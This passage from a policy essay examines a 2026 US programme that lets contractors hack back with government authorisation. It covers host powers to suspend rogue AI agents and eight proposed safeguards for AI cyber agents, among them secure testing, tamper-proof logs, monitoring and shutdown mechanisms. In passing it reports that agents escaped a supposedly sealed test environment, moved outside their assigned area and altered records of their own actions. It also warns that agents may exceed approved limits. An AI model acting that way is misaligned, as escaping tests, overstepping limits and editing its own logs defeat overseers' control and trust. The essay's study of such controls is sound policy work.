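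Yet CSIS also reports that many large companies are eager to act against criminals and resent being unable to. It wants Congress to grant participants blanket legal protection for a year and then reconsider. In April, four months before the memorandum, Defense One (2026) found support among federal contractors, some of which were already bidding for work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law finds that most of the enthusiasm comes from security firms whose business already suits offensive work, and that industry at large is less keen.

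These accounts are compatible. A specialist contractor with one government customer has much to gain and few foreign sales to lose, while a cloud company has customers in dozens of countries, any of whom might ask whether its software could be used against them. The programme is therefore likely to attract firms that are good at breaking into systems more readily than firms that own the systems agents run on, although the owners are more useful for stopping an agent.

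### Advance permission for hosts

In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Roberto Baldoni, a former head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, starts from the owners' advantage. Governments would decide in advance when a provider may intervene against an agent on systems the provider controls. The provider could then revoke the agent's access, isolate or suspend the agent, or put the system into a safe mode. These measures are meant to be narrow and reversible. Public authorities would take over if stopping the agent required anything more.

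Baldoni would give a company's defensive agents similar freedom to block connections or redirect traffic within set limits. They would always need a government's authorisation to enter an adversary's or another country's systems.

This fits rogue agents better than the August 2026 memorandum does, because a host can suspend an agent without knowing whose it is or what its operator intended. In July 2026 Modal could have suspended the hijacked application while the investigation continued, and OpenAI could have halted its own tests.

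Hosts can already do most of this under their contracts, so permission alone would change little. Setting thresholds for when a host ought to act would help more. OpenAI's staff had an early warning on 27 June but saw no need to stop the test. A rule requiring them to suspend a test after any unexplained movement outside its assigned area would have removed that discretion. It would also interrupt many harmless tests, which is presumably why a developer might not adopt it voluntarily.

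The No-IP case shows that reversible measures can still cause harm. Microsoft reversed its redirection, but customers still lost several days of service. Suspending a hijacked agent could similarly interrupt legitimate work, such as handling hospital appointments. Advance permission would therefore need a time limit, a quick way for the customer to object, and a rule about who pays for mistakes. Baldoni doesn't set these out. A provider with legal protection but no duty to compensate might suspend agents too readily.

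Hosts also cannot act against an agent that runs on an attacker's own hardware, or one that they haven't noticed. If an agent were spread across data centres in several countries, those countries would have to agree on compatible rules. Baldoni recognises this in calling for common American and European procedures.

### If the government's hackers are agents

Companies in the American programme may want to use agents themselves. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that such an agent could exceed its approved limits at machine speed and make its company forfeit the bond. The deeper difficulty is that an official who approves an autonomous operation in writing approves only a goal and some limits, and learns what the agent did only afterwards. At Hugging Face, for example, nobody directed the agents' thousands of individual steps.

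Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes eight safeguards for this situation:

1. Test each AI system in a realistic but secure copy of a computer network.
2. Have senior officials certify that the system is fit for use, and notify committees of Congress of the decision and the reasons.
3. Monitor it in real time during testing and use.
4. Build in ways to constrain it or shut it down, and train operators to use them.
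5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can tamper with.
6. Limit it to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Increase the penalties for companies that breach their contracts or act carelessly.
8. Report any operation that exceeds its limits to Congress, and to the public as far as possible.

The July intrusion supports several of these measures. Some agents altered the record of their own actions, so logs that an agent can edit are not enough. The intrusion also began in a test environment that OpenAI thought was sealed, so everything else on the list depends on secure testing. Monitoring is less reassuring, since the warning of 27 June did not stop the test. It is useful only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to a warning.

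The safeguards concern the agent and the company that uses it, and mostly protect the government from surprises. None of them gives the owner of a wrongly damaged foreign server notice or compensation. The memorandum has the same gap, and states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. A combined scheme could easily fill this gap by borrowing from the courts, with a bond that pays injured parties and an office where they can complain. A more restrictive scheme would let agents collect information but keep a person in charge of anything that alters or destroys a system. That would be slower, but the delay should matter little because most operations against criminal groups are planned over weeks.

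### A weaker ban

A company that hacks back for itself still breaks the law after the memorandum. Under the programme, a government decides whether to act instead of the victim, and private staff carry out the decision. This isn't clearly a breach of the Paris Call, whose wording does not cover hacking on a government's behalf. But the commercial agreements blur the distinction between hacking for a government and hacking for a victim. If a bank pays a contractor to propose an operation against a gang that robbed it, the operation serves both the bank and the government.

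The programme conflicts more clearly with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's norm against private offensive operations than with the UN norm on proxies, though no state voted on the Commission's norm. Whether the programme conflicts with the UN norm depends on what each operation does. Spying on a scammer's server may break no international rule, while disabling a foreign company's network might.

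Government control rebuts the charge of vigilantism but makes the United States responsible for the results. The memorandum repeatedly says that companies act under the government's direction and control, which is very close to the legal test for attributing their conduct to a state. The PostQuantum critique concludes that Washington cannot offer its control as reassurance and also deny responsibility. That is correct for approved operations, and it is an improvement for an injured country, which then knows which government to approach. Responsibility would be harder to establish if a contractor ignored its instructions.

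The damage to the norm may come mainly from other governments imitating the United States. The critic used to cite American policy to dissuade governments from building private hacking programmes, but can no longer do so. Another government could copy the memorandum, vet its own companies and define "criminal" more broadly. It is too early to know whether any will, but American objections would carry less weight.

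The programme may also make foreign hosting companies less cooperative. They often take down criminal servers within hours when a researcher asks, assuming that the researcher isn't working for a government's hackers. If they start to doubt that, they may respond more slowly to everyone, including a victim who only wants a rogue agent switched off.

The older norm was that companies should not hack outside their own networks. The United States now allows it with the government's written permission. How much of the norm survives will depend on how freely officials give that permission and whether they prosecute companies that act without it. So far there is no public record of any such permissions or prosecutions.
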